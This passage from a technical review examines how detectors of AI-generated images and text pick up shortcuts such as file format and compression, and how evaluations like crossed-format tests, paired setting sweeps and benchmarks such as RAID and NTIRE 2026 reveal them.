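Photographs from the web are mostly JPEGs, while researchers who generate images tend to save them as PNGs. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this split in six common data sets, although one of them stored its JPEG-compressed photographs as PNGs. In GenImage, most of the photographs have a JPEG quality of 96 and the fakes have no JPEG compression. A detector can easily learn to tell the two apart by compression traces, which are present in almost every photograph, instead of by the traces of a generator,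 which are subtle and vary between tools. If the test set has the same split, this shortcut works there too, so the test cannot reveal it.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) examined 250 photographs and 250 fakes from a collection of faces. All the photographs used one quantisation table and all the fakes used another, so a program could have separated the classes from the file headers alone. A version of the detector AIDE reached an AUC of 0.9961 on this collection, but the paper does not estimate how much of that result came from generation traces and how much from compression. The detectors' performance then collapsed on a collection of screenshots, which had all gone through the same rescaling and recompression. This could mean that the detectors had lost a compression cue or that they could not handle a new kind of picture.

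The problem is older than modern image generators. In *Experimental Evaluation of an Algorithm for the Detection of Tampered JPEG Images*, Cattaneo, Roscigno and Ferraro Petrillo (2014) tested a program for detecting edited JPEGs. They used CASIA TIDE, then the standard data set for this task, and found an anomaly in many of its images. They then wrote a variant of the program that scored higher by exploiting the anomaly. Later that year, in *A Possible Pitfall in the Experimental Analysis of Tampering Detection Algorithms*, Cattaneo and Roscigno (2014) assembled a replacement data set with an even spread of JPEG quality, and the program performed worse on it. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues explain in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* that the edited and unedited images in CASIA TIDE had different quality factors.

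Grommelt and colleagues showed the same thing for generated images. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on each of GenImage's eight generators and tested it on all eight. When they compressed the test images at quality 95, a barely visible change, mean accuracy was 53.9%, close to guessing. Nearly all the errors were fakes that the detectors now classified as photographs.

To check whether compression had just destroyed the generators' traces, Grommelt and colleagues gave uncompressed PNG photographs of faces to the detector trained on Midjourney images. It correctly classified 80.5% of them as real, rising to 94.8% after compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Photographs have no generation traces to destroy, so the detector must have been using compression itself as a sign of authenticity.

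They then removed the difference from the training data by keeping only photographs of quality 96 and compressing the fakes to match. Mean accuracy on images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, but performance across generators improved only marginally. Performance across generators improved more when they also matched image sizes. Each generator produces images of a fixed size, while photographs vary, and a detector that shrinks every input to 224 by 224 pixels can pick up traces of how much each image was shrunk. With compression and size matched, mean accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer, even though the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

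These gains of 11.1 and 11.7 points are averages over detectors trained on three closely related models, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. The new detectors were also tested on fakes saved as JPEGs of quality 96, whereas the older figures seem to come from the original files. Matching raised the averages, but detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's. The shared size had probably inflated the earlier result on Wukong, while reliance on size and compression had lowered the detectors' scores on other generators.

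A difference in file format between real and fake images can distort a test even if the detector had no training set to learn it from. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found that one training-free detector had a higher AUC on GenImage after heavy JPEG compression. They attribute the rise to the photographs, which were already JPEGs and so were degraded less at first than the PNG fakes. Even after they equalised the formats, the same detector's AUC on BigGAN images rose from 0.879 to 0.979 when they lowered the JPEG quality from 95 to 50. They trace this to the way BigGAN's small, enlarged images respond to compression.

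### Making the fakes from the photographs

A more thorough way to match two classes is to make one from the other. Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, passed 179,257 photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and used the results as fakes. Each fake has the same subject, size and proportions as its original and should differ only in the traces the decoder leaves. The detector of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, relies on the same idea.

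Sundara Rajan and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one by Corvi and colleagues, which used the same photographs and network design but fakes generated from text at 256 by 256 pixels. Many of the photographs were larger, so the earlier detector's training procedure often shrank parts of photographs but never shrank the fakes. When Sundara Rajan's team shrank fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the earlier detector's scores soon dropped sharply, while the new detector's fell gradually. The team also tested images from another generator, Playground, after random compression, resizing, blur and colour changes. The earlier detector caught 24.3% of these, and the better of two aligned versions of the new detector caught 76.4%.

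Sundara Rajan and colleagues replaced all the photographs in the training data with abstract textures drawn by short graphics programs. The resulting detectors caught at least 95% of unprocessed fakes from each of six sources, but they also flagged 15–17% of genuine photographs as fake.

Guillaro and colleagues published the bias-free method, or B-Free, in 2025. They gave 51,517 photographs to the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally repaints a selected area, without selecting an area. The model regenerated each picture with the same content, using the diffusion steps as well as the decoder. The researchers also added versions in which the model had replaced an object, and restored the original background in some of them.

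To measure what each change contributed, Guillaro and colleagues trained the same network on fakes made in different ways and averaged its results over ten test sets. All versions used blurring and JPEG compression during training.

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Photographs passed through an autoencoder | 94.6% | 80.7% |
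| Photographs regenerated with diffusion | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| The same, with replaced objects and further alterations | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Making the fakes directly from the photographs added about 19 points of balanced accuracy but only one point of AUC, so most of that gain came from scores moving to the correct side of the 0.5 threshold. Replacing objects and making other alterations improved both measures. The new training data also helped an existing design, RINE, whose balanced accuracy rose to 83.2% from 65.0% with its usual ProGAN training images.

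These methods match the subject and size of each pair, but do not fully match encoding history. Some of the photographs that Sundara Rajan and colleagues used had traces of WebP compression that the autoencoder did not reproduce. Their detector therefore learned to associate WebP with photographs, and its scores for fakes fell drastically as WebP compression increased. The detector trained on textures, which had never been WebP files, was much less sensitive to this compression.

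JPEG causes a similar problem because it removes fine detail from a photograph and the autoencoder restores some, so the reconstruction has more fine detail than its original. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that the detector SAFE flagged 93% of reconstructions, but far fewer after they removed a little of the finest detail. This may also have removed some genuine traces of the decoder, though they doubt that explains the whole drop. Their method copies the finest detail from each photograph into its reconstruction and then blends the two images. They report that it gives a 12.4% improvement on a version of GenImage in which they compressed the fakes to match the photographs.

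Close matching also has a drawback, because all the fakes may carry the traces of one autoencoder. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) therefore adds fakes made by a different kind of network. The better aligned detector of Sundara Rajan and colleagues detected only 25.9% of images from FLUX.1-dev, whose autoencoder differs substantially from the one in training, compared with 3.2% for the detector of Corvi and colleagues. Alignment had helped, but the training data still lacked the traces of FLUX.1-dev's autoencoder.

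### A shortcut that changed form

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* is the most detailed study of a format shortcut. It examines a detector of fake photographs in marketplace reviews, where a forged picture can support a refund claim. Kuturin and colleagues collected 169,751 review photographs, which arrived as WebP files because the hosting service had converted them. They generated 16,776 fakes with ten tools and stored them as JPEGs of quality 85. No product appeared in both the training and the test data. The detector combined features from a large pretrained network with 44 forensic features, hand-designed measurements of the pixel grid that respond to compression. A small network turned the combined features into a score.

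The detector had a PR-AUC of 0.9999 on the files as collected. When Kuturin and colleagues converted the test fakes to WebP, the format of the photographs, its PR-AUC fell to 0.7254 and its recall at 95% precision fell from 100% to 34.0%.

They ran the same test on five public detectors to see whether WebP conversion destroys the signs of synthesis. The detectors' PR-AUC changed by at most 0.07, and it rose for two of them. This is only weak evidence that the signs survive, because even the best of the five had a PR-AUC of only 0.300, against a chance level of 0.092, so the scores had little room to fall. The team's other models provide better evidence. A version built on DINOv3 lost only 0.032, and models that they later trained on WebP files of both classes scored about 0.98 on such files. Plenty of signs therefore survived the conversion, but the original detector had not learned to use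 them.

Kuturin and colleagues tried to fix this by converting the fakes to WebP before training. The retrained detector reached a PR-AUC of 0.9976 on a test set converted the same way, but it caught only 24.7% of fakes in their stored JPEG form and gave the median fake a 0.0004 probability of being fake. The photographs had gone through the hosting service's encoder and the fakes through the team's own, and the detector had learned to recognise the team's encoder. In a small manual check, it labelled every file from this encoder as fake, including genuine photographs.

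For the next repair, Kuturin and colleagues resized every image in both classes to 1,200 pixels on its long side and saved it as a WebP of quality 80. They also removed the forensic features. PR-AUC on the native test, which used photographs and fakes as the team had stored them, rose from 0.673 to 0.854. Because they had made both changes at once, they then trained all four combinations of the two, three times each.

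| Mean PR-AUC on native files | Only fakes re-encoded for training | Both classes re-encoded alike |
|---|---|---|
| With forensic features | 0.680 | 0.892 |
| Without forensic features | 0.716 | 0.857 |

Encoding both classes alike raised the score by 0.176 on average across the two rows, with a standard error of 0.009. Removing the forensic features made no difference on average, because the features lowered the score by 0.036 when only the fakes had been re-encoded and raised it by about as much when both classes had. The team therefore kept them in the final detector. If it had tested only the two changes together, it would have credited both with the gain and discarded useful features.

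Giving both classes the same final encoding does not erase the traces of earlier encoding. On the symmetrically encoded data, the forensic features alone had a PR-AUC of 0.7145, where chance was 0.254. Some of this signal may come from traces of synthesis, which these features can also detect. When the team assigned the final format at random, the PR-AUC fell to 0.5927, so at least part of the signal probably came from encoding history. The complete detector hardly depended on the forensic features, which added 0.0009 to its PR-AUC on this data.

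To test whether format still affected the decisions, the team scored 1,500 photographs and 1,500 fakes under eight encoding histories, including JPEG at two quality levels and WebP once or twice. The final detector's PR-AUC stayed between 0.947 and 0.997, and the median image's probability varied by only 0.0001. Yet 33.0% of the images crossed the threshold under at least one history, including 59.1% of the fakes, which implies about 7% of the photographs. Someone who tried all eight histories could therefore have got at least 59.1% of these fakes past the detector without changing what the images showed.

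The experiment also exposes a weakness in tests on held-out generators. Before encoding both classes alike, Kuturin and colleagues held out one generator at a time and obtained a PR-AUC of at least 0.99 for six of the ten. They distrusted these results because fakes from every generator had the same file history, so a detector could recognise a new generator's images by their format. Some of the generators were also closely related. In the final design, they held out whole families and tested on files with the same final encoding. PR-AUC was 0.979 for FLUX, 0.921 for GPT Image 2 and 0.919 for Nano Banana, and recall at 95% precision was 91%, 73% and 74% respectively.

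The detector carried over to unfamiliar families, though less well than the earlier figures suggested. Each result comes from a single training run. The test sets also contained only 629–815 fakes, because the team dropped any fake whose product also appeared in training. Dropping fakes can change their prevalence, which affects PR-AUC, so the difference from the scores on familiar generators is only a rough measure of how much performance drops on an unfamiliar family.

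### An inflated score or destroyed evidence?

When performance falls after a change of format, the old test may be at fault. In the marketplace experiment, most of the error was in the old test, because the detector's 0.9999 had measured its ability to tell a WebP from a JPEG. Suppose the company in the running example converts its familiar fakes to JPEG and finds that recall on them also drops to about 60%. The new tool's fakes may then be no harder to detect than the old ones, and the company should doubt the 92%.

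Compression can also destroy real evidence. Quantisation removes fine patterns, including some that generators leave, and strong compression may remove so many that no detector could succeed. In that case, the original score was a fair measure of performance on uncompressed files. Recall on fakes drops with either explanation, so testers need other measurements to tell them apart.

Grommelt and colleagues' control on photographs is one such measurement. Another is the size and direction of the change in each image's score. Ricker and colleagues define the score shift as

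Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x),

where C(x) is the estimated probability that image x is AI-generated and T(x) is the converted image. They average the shift separately over photographs and fakes. If the conversion only obscures evidence, they expect both groups to move towards 0.5, so that the two averages roughly cancel. If the detector treats compression as a sign of one class, both groups should move towards that class.

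They tested the idea by training three detectors on 800 photographs and 800 images generated by FLUX. For one detector, they compressed images of both classes at random during training. For the second, they compressed only the photographs, and for the third, only the FLUX images. The table shows the mean shifts over a range of JPEG quality levels.

| Images compressed in training | Mean shift of photographs | Mean shift of fakes |
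|---|---|---|
| Both classes, at random | +0.077 | −0.030 |
| Photographs only | −0.489 | −0.571 |
| Fakes only | +0.624 | +0.252 |

The method works well here because the cause was known. It is less conclusive for a detector whose history is unknown, because losing evidence does not always move scores towards 0.5. A detector may score every image near 0 unless it finds signs of synthesis. Compression would then lower the scores of fakes but not change those of photographs, so the averages would not cancel even though the detector had learned nothing about format. A clear shift in the scores of photographs is therefore more informative than the sum of the two averages.

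Accuracy can rise while a detector becomes less trustworthy. When Ricker and colleagues compressed photographs and Synthbuster fakes more strongly, AIDE's scores moved towards "real" for both, but its mean accuracy and AUC improved. All six published detectors they tested showed some systematic shift, although B-Free was stable under light and moderate JPEG compression. Some detectors were affected more by WebP than by JPEG, possibly because their training data contained no WebP files.

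New formats can also add misleading evidence. JPEG AI, a recent standard, compresses images with neural networks, and its decoder leaves traces similar to those of an image generator. *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024) tested several detectors on genuine photographs saved in this format. At the strongest compression, one detector trained on ProGAN images wrongly flagged 94% of everyday photographs as fake, up from 1%, and its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.56. At the lightest compression, its false positive rate was still 1%. In the same paper, ordinary JPEG, WebP and HEIC (the format of many phone cameras) instead mainly caused one of the detectors to miss fakes.

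In this case the detector may have learned real traces of a neural decoder, but those traces no longer show that the content is synthetic. Detectors trained on reconstructed photographs may be especially likely to mistake real JPEG AI photographs for fakes, because they were trained to label a photograph as fake once it has passed through an autoencoder, and JPEG AI puts every picture through a very similar process.

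### The crossed design

A crossed test includes both classes in every format. Testers save each photograph and each fake as a PNG, a JPEG and a WebP, score all the files, and compare every format of photograph with every format of fake. Three formats give nine pairings, but each image needs only three scores. At a fixed threshold, recall depends only on the format of the fakes, and the false positive rate depends only on the format of the photographs.

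Suppose a detector was trained on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. The table gives the AUC to expect in four pairings if the detector relies entirely on one kind of evidence.

| Photographs | Fakes | Relies on format | Relies on synthesis traces that JPEG destroys | Relies on synthesis traces that survive JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | PNG | Near 1 | High | High |
| PNG | PNG | About 0.5 | High | High |
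| JPEG | JPEG | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | High |
| PNG | JPEG | Near 0 | About 0.5 | High |

Testing with JPEG photographs and PNG fakes, as in training, cannot separate the three cases. If both classes are JPEGs, a low AUC could mean that the detector relies on file format or that compression destroyed the evidence it uses. Testing both classes as PNGs shows which is more likely. Reversing the training formats reveals reliance on format most clearly, because a detector that relies on it will rank compressed fakes below uncompressed photographs. Real detectors use a mixture of cues, so their results will usually fall between these columns.

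Most published robustness tests apply the same conversion to both classes, so they include only the pairings in which the formats match. Ricker and colleagues show that such tests can miss a detector's reliance on compression. The detector that had learned to associate compression with photographs and the one that had learned to associate it with fakes had very similar results when both classes had the same JPEG quality. Their accuracy varied strongly when the qualities differed. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports consistently high performance after training on PNGs and testing on PNGs and on JPEGs of two qualities. These tests apparently also use one format at a time for both classes. They are good evidence that the detector tolerates JPEG, but do not show how it would handle JPEG photographs mixed with PNG fakes.

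The design needs photographs that have never been compressed, since a PNG made from a JPEG would be wrongly counted as uncompressed. Ricker and colleagues used RAISE, a collection of photographs in raw camera format. If only compressed photographs are available, testers can still give every image the same final encoding, but it may interact with the earlier one. Kuturin and colleagues prepared a version of their data in which both classes ended as JPEGs, but never ran it. Their fakes had been JPEGs before and would have been compressed twice on the same grid of blocks, while the photographs had since been converted to WebP and had lost their original grid. The detector could have learned this difference instead. As a precaution, their code shifts each image by a random 0–7 pixels before compression.

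A quicker version of the test assigns each file one format at random, so that format and label are unrelated. Kuturin and colleagues did this with their eight encoding histories, choosing one for each file with a code computed from its name. The final detector had a PR-AUC of 0.977 on the mixture and 0.975 on the native files. The detector trained with only the fakes re-encoded had 0.846 and 0.912, respectively. This version shows whether format matters overall, but finding which format causes the problem requires the full set of pairings.

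A crossed test should also include native files, left as they arrived. A detector that does well on native files and poorly when the formats match is probably relying on format. The reverse pattern suggests that preparing the training data introduced a new cue, as it did when Kuturin and colleagues re-encoded only the fakes. Measuring how much recall falls as compression becomes stronger requires a separate test at a series of quality settings.

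### Native or equalised files?

Researchers disagree about which kind of file should provide the main result. Kuturin and colleagues call the native test decisive because it contains the files that a detector would have to classify in use. Their results partly support this argument. The detector trained on re-encoded fakes scored 0.998 on its equalised test and 0.680 on native files, and a platform that relied on the equalised result would have installed a detector that missed three-quarters of the fakes. Each extra compression used in equalising may also remove traces present in the original upload.

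Other researchers equalise the files so that format cannot explain the result. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image as a JPEG with identical quantisation tables before comparing detectors. Guillaro and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both compress GenImage's fakes to match its photographs. Equalising the files is the better test of whether a detector has learned anything about synthesis. Format is also a fragile cue even where it works, because anyone can change it by taking a screenshot or resaving the file, and honest users routinely do.

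The native test in the marketplace study could not detect reliance on file format, the worst shortcut in the study, because its photographs were all WebP and its fakes were all JPEG. The original detector had scored 0.9999 on these same files. The test revealed the next detector's failure only because that detector had learned a different shortcut.

The files also differed somewhat from those a marketplace would receive. The photographs had already been through the hosting service, whereas users would normally upload files straight from a phone or an editing program. Kuturin and colleagues had cropped the generators' output and converted it to JPEG themselves. "Native" files in a research collection often reflect how the researchers obtained them, and the method may differ between classes in ways it would not on a platform.

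A platform can avoid much of the conflict by choosing where the detector runs. If the marketplace scored images after its hosting service had converted them, photographs and fakes would all have the same final encoding, and a realistic test would also be an equalised one. Testers could reproduce that encoding by uploading both classes to the service and downloading the results. Earlier differences, such as a phone's own JPEG compression, would remain, but they would also be present when the detector was in use. If the detector has to run on raw uploads, the platform needs photographs and fakes submitted by real users, and a crossed test to check that a good score does not depend on their formats.

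## What do changes of parameter settings show?

The detector in the running example catches 60% of fakes from the new tool, but that figure applies only to the settings used to make the test images. Most generators let users adjust the output, and the software that later compresses or resizes a file has settings too. Changing one setting and retesting the detector can show what it relies on more precisely than testing it on another new tool.

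### Generation and processing settings

Users choose generation settings before the tool creates content, and processing settings when they save, resize or share the finished file. Photographs and human-written texts have no generation settings, but they go through processing just as fakes do. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models produce text.

| Setting | What it controls | What it changes in the file |
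|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale (images) | How strongly the prompt steers the image | Contrast, colour and exposure |
| Number of steps (images) | How many passes the generator makes from noise to picture | Leftover noise and unfinished detail |
| Sampler (images) | The rule for getting from one step to the next | Fine texture |
| Resolution (images) | How many pixels the generator produces | How much fine detail there is to carry traces |
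| Temperature (text) | How readily the model picks less likely tokens | The share of surprising words |
| Nucleus sampling, or top-p (text) | Limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p | Removes the rarest words |
| Repetition penalty (text) | Makes tokens that have already appeared less likely | Less repetition, more unusual vocabulary |
| Compression quality | How coarsely the encoder rounds its values | Fine patterns and block edges |
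| Resizing | The number of pixels in the finished image | Blurs or shifts regular patterns |
| Audio bit rate | How much data the encoder may use per second | Quiet and high-pitched detail |

Guidance and temperature have simple definitions. With guidance, an image generator makes two predictions at each step, one using the prompt and one ignoring it. It then combines them with a guidance scale w:

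prediction used = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

At w = 1, this is the prediction with the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. *Alchemist* (2025), a paper on training data for image generators, warns that excessive guidance overexposes images. *How Much To Guide* (2025) found that a higher guidance scale sometimes worsened both image quality and the match to the prompt, and recommends staying near each model's usual value.

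Temperature, T, changes the probability p of each possible next token to a value proportional to p^(1/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures near zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

The effect of resolution is less clear. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) generated medical images at 32, 64 and 128 pixels across, and the smallest were the hardest for most classifiers to recognise as fake. But in REALIS, Gushchin and colleagues found that classifiers had a lower AUC and missed substantially more fakes among the highest-resolution images. The medical study changed the resolution deliberately, whereas REALIS sorted existing images by resolution, and Gushchin and colleagues caution that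 subject matter may explain part of the pattern.

Detection scores for a single video generator can also vary widely with the type of input it is given. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), the detector Effort scored 99.6% on videos that VideoCrafter made from text, but 58.3% on those it made from a still image. A single recall figure for VideoCrafter would therefore mean little without the settings used to make the videos.

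Some benchmarks count each parameter setting as a separate generator. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) lists Latent Diffusion three times and GLIDE three times, with different guidance or numbers of steps, and averages these entries with the other generators. Two models therefore supply six of the results in the average.

### Comparing an item with itself

A new generator may differ from the old ones in its design, training data and default settings, so a drop in the classifier's recall could have many causes. Changing a setting on the same generator keeps its design and training data fixed. Testers can also reuse the prompt and the random seed, which determines the generator's initial noise, and compare two versions of each item.

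Suppose the company generates 1,000 images at the new tool's default number of steps and 1,000 more from the same prompts and seeds at half that number. Recall falls from 60% to 55%. If the two sets had been unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 percentage points. With pairs, only the images whose result changed contribute to the difference. Let b be the number that the detector caught at first and then missed, c the number that went the other way, and n the number of pairs:

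standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If b is 80 and c is 30, the standard error is 1.0 points. Pairing more than halves it, because an image that is easy to detect in both versions cancels out.

The two versions match more closely for some settings than for others. Compressing an image leaves the picture the same, but changing the guidance can rearrange the composition even with the same seed. A higher temperature soon leads to a different text, since each token affects all the later ones. A temperature test therefore compares two different answers to the same prompt, so it needs many prompts to average out differences in their content.

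Changing a generation setting does not alter the photographs or human texts, so at a fixed threshold the false positive rate cannot change, and any change in AUC must come from the fakes. Processing settings affect both classes, so testers have to track the scores of both.

### Reading a score curve

Testers can plot a detector's average score on fake images against a setting such as JPEG quality. Suppose a detector was trained on images with JPEG qualities from 70 to 100. If its average score falls from 0.90 at quality 100 to 0.80 at 70 and 0.60 at 40, compression is probably removing evidence gradually. If the score is still 0.88 at quality 70 but only 0.35 at 65, the detector probably depends on the quality range it was trained on, because such a small change in quality is unlikely to destroy so much evidence. Testers could check this by retraining the detector on qualities down to 50.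 If the drop then moves to just below 50, the training range was the cause.

A jump in recall can have other causes. If most scores lie close to the threshold, recall may drop suddenly even though the scores change smoothly, so it helps to plot both. The software may also change its behaviour at a certain value, as with some JPEG encoders, which store colour at full resolution only above a certain quality. Finally, the generated content itself may change abruptly, as text does at high temperatures.

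A smooth decline can have causes other than disappearing evidence. The average can fall gradually even when each image's score drops suddenly, if the drops occur at different quality settings. Training examples may also become gradually rarer towards the edge of the training range. A format shortcut can produce a smooth curve too, but it also shifts the scores of real photographs, so plotting their curve on the same graph can help reveal it.

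### Text settings from RAID onwards

The standard early test of generation settings for text is *RAID*, a benchmark by Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024). They took roughly 2,000 human documents from each of eight domains, including news, recipes and poetry, and prompted 11 language models to write a text with each document's title. Each model wrote one text per title with greedy decoding and another with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. The open models also wrote one each way with a repetition penalty of 1.2. This produced 509,014 machine-written texts, before the team added deliberately altered versions, such as ones with misspellings.

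They tested 12 detectors on these texts, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. Detectors did better on greedy text than on sampled text. The paper's summary gives a drop in recall of up to 38 points from the repetition penalty, but some individual drops were much larger. Binoculars, one of the best detectors, caught 72.4% of sampled texts from open models without chat training, but only 0.6% when those models used the penalty. It flagged about 5% of human texts at the same threshold, so it was less likely to flag the penalised texts than human writing.

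Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, examined settings in finer steps. They gave prompts for 2,000 human texts from RAID to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, and generated answers at 37 settings. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

| Temperature | Perplexity of the generated texts | AUC of Binoculars | AUC of Fast-DetectGPT |
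|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 | 0.942 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
| 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| 1.2 | 7,049 | 0.006 | 0.261 |
| 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |

When Llama's temperature rose from 0.9 to 1.1, the AUC of Binoculars fell from 0.945 to 0.020. Binoculars compares the predictions of two related language models and assumes that human writing is more surprising than machine writing. Above a temperature of 1, Llama's texts became far more surprising than the human ones, so the assumption failed. Binoculars does not learn from labelled texts, so the sudden fall does not mark the edge of a trained range.

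A detector with an AUC near zero still separates the two classes, but with its scores reversed. Binoculars did this almost perfectly at a repetition penalty of 1.1, and Dubois and colleagues point out that a second threshold for unusually high values could fix the problem. In another test, Fast-DetectGPT lost the distinction more completely. With a repetition penalty of only 1.05, its AUC was 0.444 and its scores for human and machine texts overlapped almost entirely, while Binoculars had an AUC of 0.071. Recall at the usual threshold would not have shown this difference on its own.

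Dubois and colleagues also trained RoBERTa classifiers on texts from different settings. The results did depend on the range of settings used in training, but only in one direction.

| Accuracy by training texts | Tested below temperature 1 | Tested at temperature 1 | Tested above temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below temperature 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| Temperature 1 | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Above temperature 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% |
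| Mixture of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% |

Training on text sampled at low temperatures did not make a classifier work on text sampled at high ones, but training on text sampled at temperature 1 did. A classifier trained on a mixture of settings worked at every setting, so text from each setting still contained evidence that a classifier could use. But its average accuracy fell to 72% when the team replaced the BBC articles in the test with news from another collection. They suspect that the classifier had mostly overfitted to the human texts in its training data.

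How far these findings apply to current text generators is uncertain. The RAID texts come from models of 2023 or earlier, and Llama-3.2-3B is far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Detector research has been slow to adopt newer models. *WaveDetect* (2026) still tests on RAID, with Llama 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The mechanism may well be the same in newer models, because any language model has to choose tokens from a probability distribution, but the temperature at which a detector fails probably differs between models. Many commercial services also offer other controls. For instance, OpenAI's presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a repeated token's score, while RAID's penalty rescales it.

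### Settings that interact

Dubois and colleagues tested 37 settings, varying one control at a time. This makes each curve easy to read but can miss what happens when users change two controls together. RAID includes a combination of this kind. The table gives Binoculars' recall on texts from open chat models.

| | No repetition penalty | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.9% | 86.6% |
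| Sampling | 99.7% | 60.6% |

Someone who started with greedy decoding and changed one setting at a time would conclude that sampling costs 0.2 points and the penalty 13.3. Together they should then cost 13.5 points and leave recall at 86.4%. The real figure was 60.6%, which is 25.8 points lower. Statisticians call this difference an interaction:

interaction = both changes − sampling only − penalty only + neither = 60.6 − 99.7 − 86.6 + 99.9 = −25.8

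Part of the interaction arises because recall cannot exceed 100%. Sampling may have lowered many scores without pushing them below the threshold, so its effect became visible only once the penalty lowered them further. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the two separate effects would together give a recall of about 78%, not 86%. That leaves about 17 points unexplained, but this figure is rough because it is hard to infer where the scores lie from a recall so close to 100%. On the same texts, the interaction was −31.6 points for Fast-DetectGPT and −10.8 for GPTZero, a commercial detector.

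Because of this interaction, text generated with a mild penalty at a low temperature may be much easier to detect than the AUC of 0.071 for a penalty of 1.05 suggests. Dubois and colleagues did not combine the penalty with a low temperature, and Dugan and colleagues found that the penalty harmed detection much less with greedy decoding than with sampling.

Testing every combination of settings soon requires a large number of tests. With five settings of four values each, changing one setting at a time takes 16 tests, while testing every combination takes 1,024. Using only two values for each setting reduces the full set to 32 tests, which is enough to find interactions between settings but not to plot curves. Another option is to test a random sample of combinations.

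### Random combinations in NTIRE 2026

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that chose transformation settings at random. NTIRE is a series of image-processing competitions, and this one used 108,750 real images, 185,750 fakes from 42 generators, and 36 types of transformation, including blur, cropping and compression. The organisers derived prompts from the real images and matched the fakes to those images in resolution, proportions and JPEG quality. They left half of the test images unchanged and applied one to five transformations in a row to the other half, each at a random strength. They used the same process for real and generated images.

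A detector's score on untouched images was a poor guide to its score on transformed ones. The winning team, MICV, had an average AUC of 0.997 on untouched images and 0.972 on transformed ones. Shallow Real almost matched it on untouched images, with 0.995, but scored only 0.834 on transformed ones. PSU did slightly better than Shallow Real on transformed images, with 0.841, although it scored only 0.923 on untouched ones.

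The published results do not show which transformation reduced performance or which ones interacted. The untouched and transformed halves contain different images, so readers cannot compare an image with its own transformed version. The random chains give a fair average over many combinations, but finding a cause would require paired versions of each image and separate results for each transformation.

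The challenge was also meant to test classifiers on unfamiliar generators and transformations, but some were less unfamiliar than planned. The organisers kept images from most of the best generators out of the training set they supplied, but MICV added its own images from commercial generators, including Nano Banana Pro, which was also used to make images for the public test. TeleAI-TeleGuard, which finished third, added three kinds of distortion to its training after inspecting the validation images. It would be sensible for developers of a real product to do the same, but the high scores partly reflect how well the teams anticipated the test.

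### Variations within one generator

Even a full sweep of a generator's settings covers only some of the images it could make. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, argue that detectors generalise badly partly because their training fakes come from fixed prompts and default settings. Their method, PROBE, makes small changes to a generator's internal workings and uses the detector's scores to find variations that the detector misses. A constraint keeps each image close to what the unmodified generator would have made from the same prompt and noise. They then retrain the detector with these images included.

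They tried this on a ResNet-50 detector with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on a DINOv2 detector with Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each detector's original training fakes came from the same generator it was paired with here. Balanced accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, rose by 14.6 points for ResNet-50 and 6.5 for DINOv2. Two further rounds with ResNet-50 added only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

Training on new variations of a familiar generator improved results on the benchmarks, even though many of the generators in them had supplied no training images. Some apparent failures on new generators may therefore come from training on too few variations of a familiar one. But Cao and colleagues measured these gains at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and training on hard fakes may simply have raised the scores of all fakes, so that more of them crossed the threshold. The modified generator is also no longer quite the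 same generator, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of new settings and new generators as cleanly as changing the guidance setting would.

### Ordinary use and stress tests

A detector's result at a given setting matters more if people often use that setting. The obvious settings to test first are the defaults, then the options that popular apps offer and the compression that platforms apply to uploads. An operator can measure that compression directly. PROBE's images, by contrast, come from a search for the detector's mistakes, so the share of them that a detector misses does not estimate its recall in normal use.

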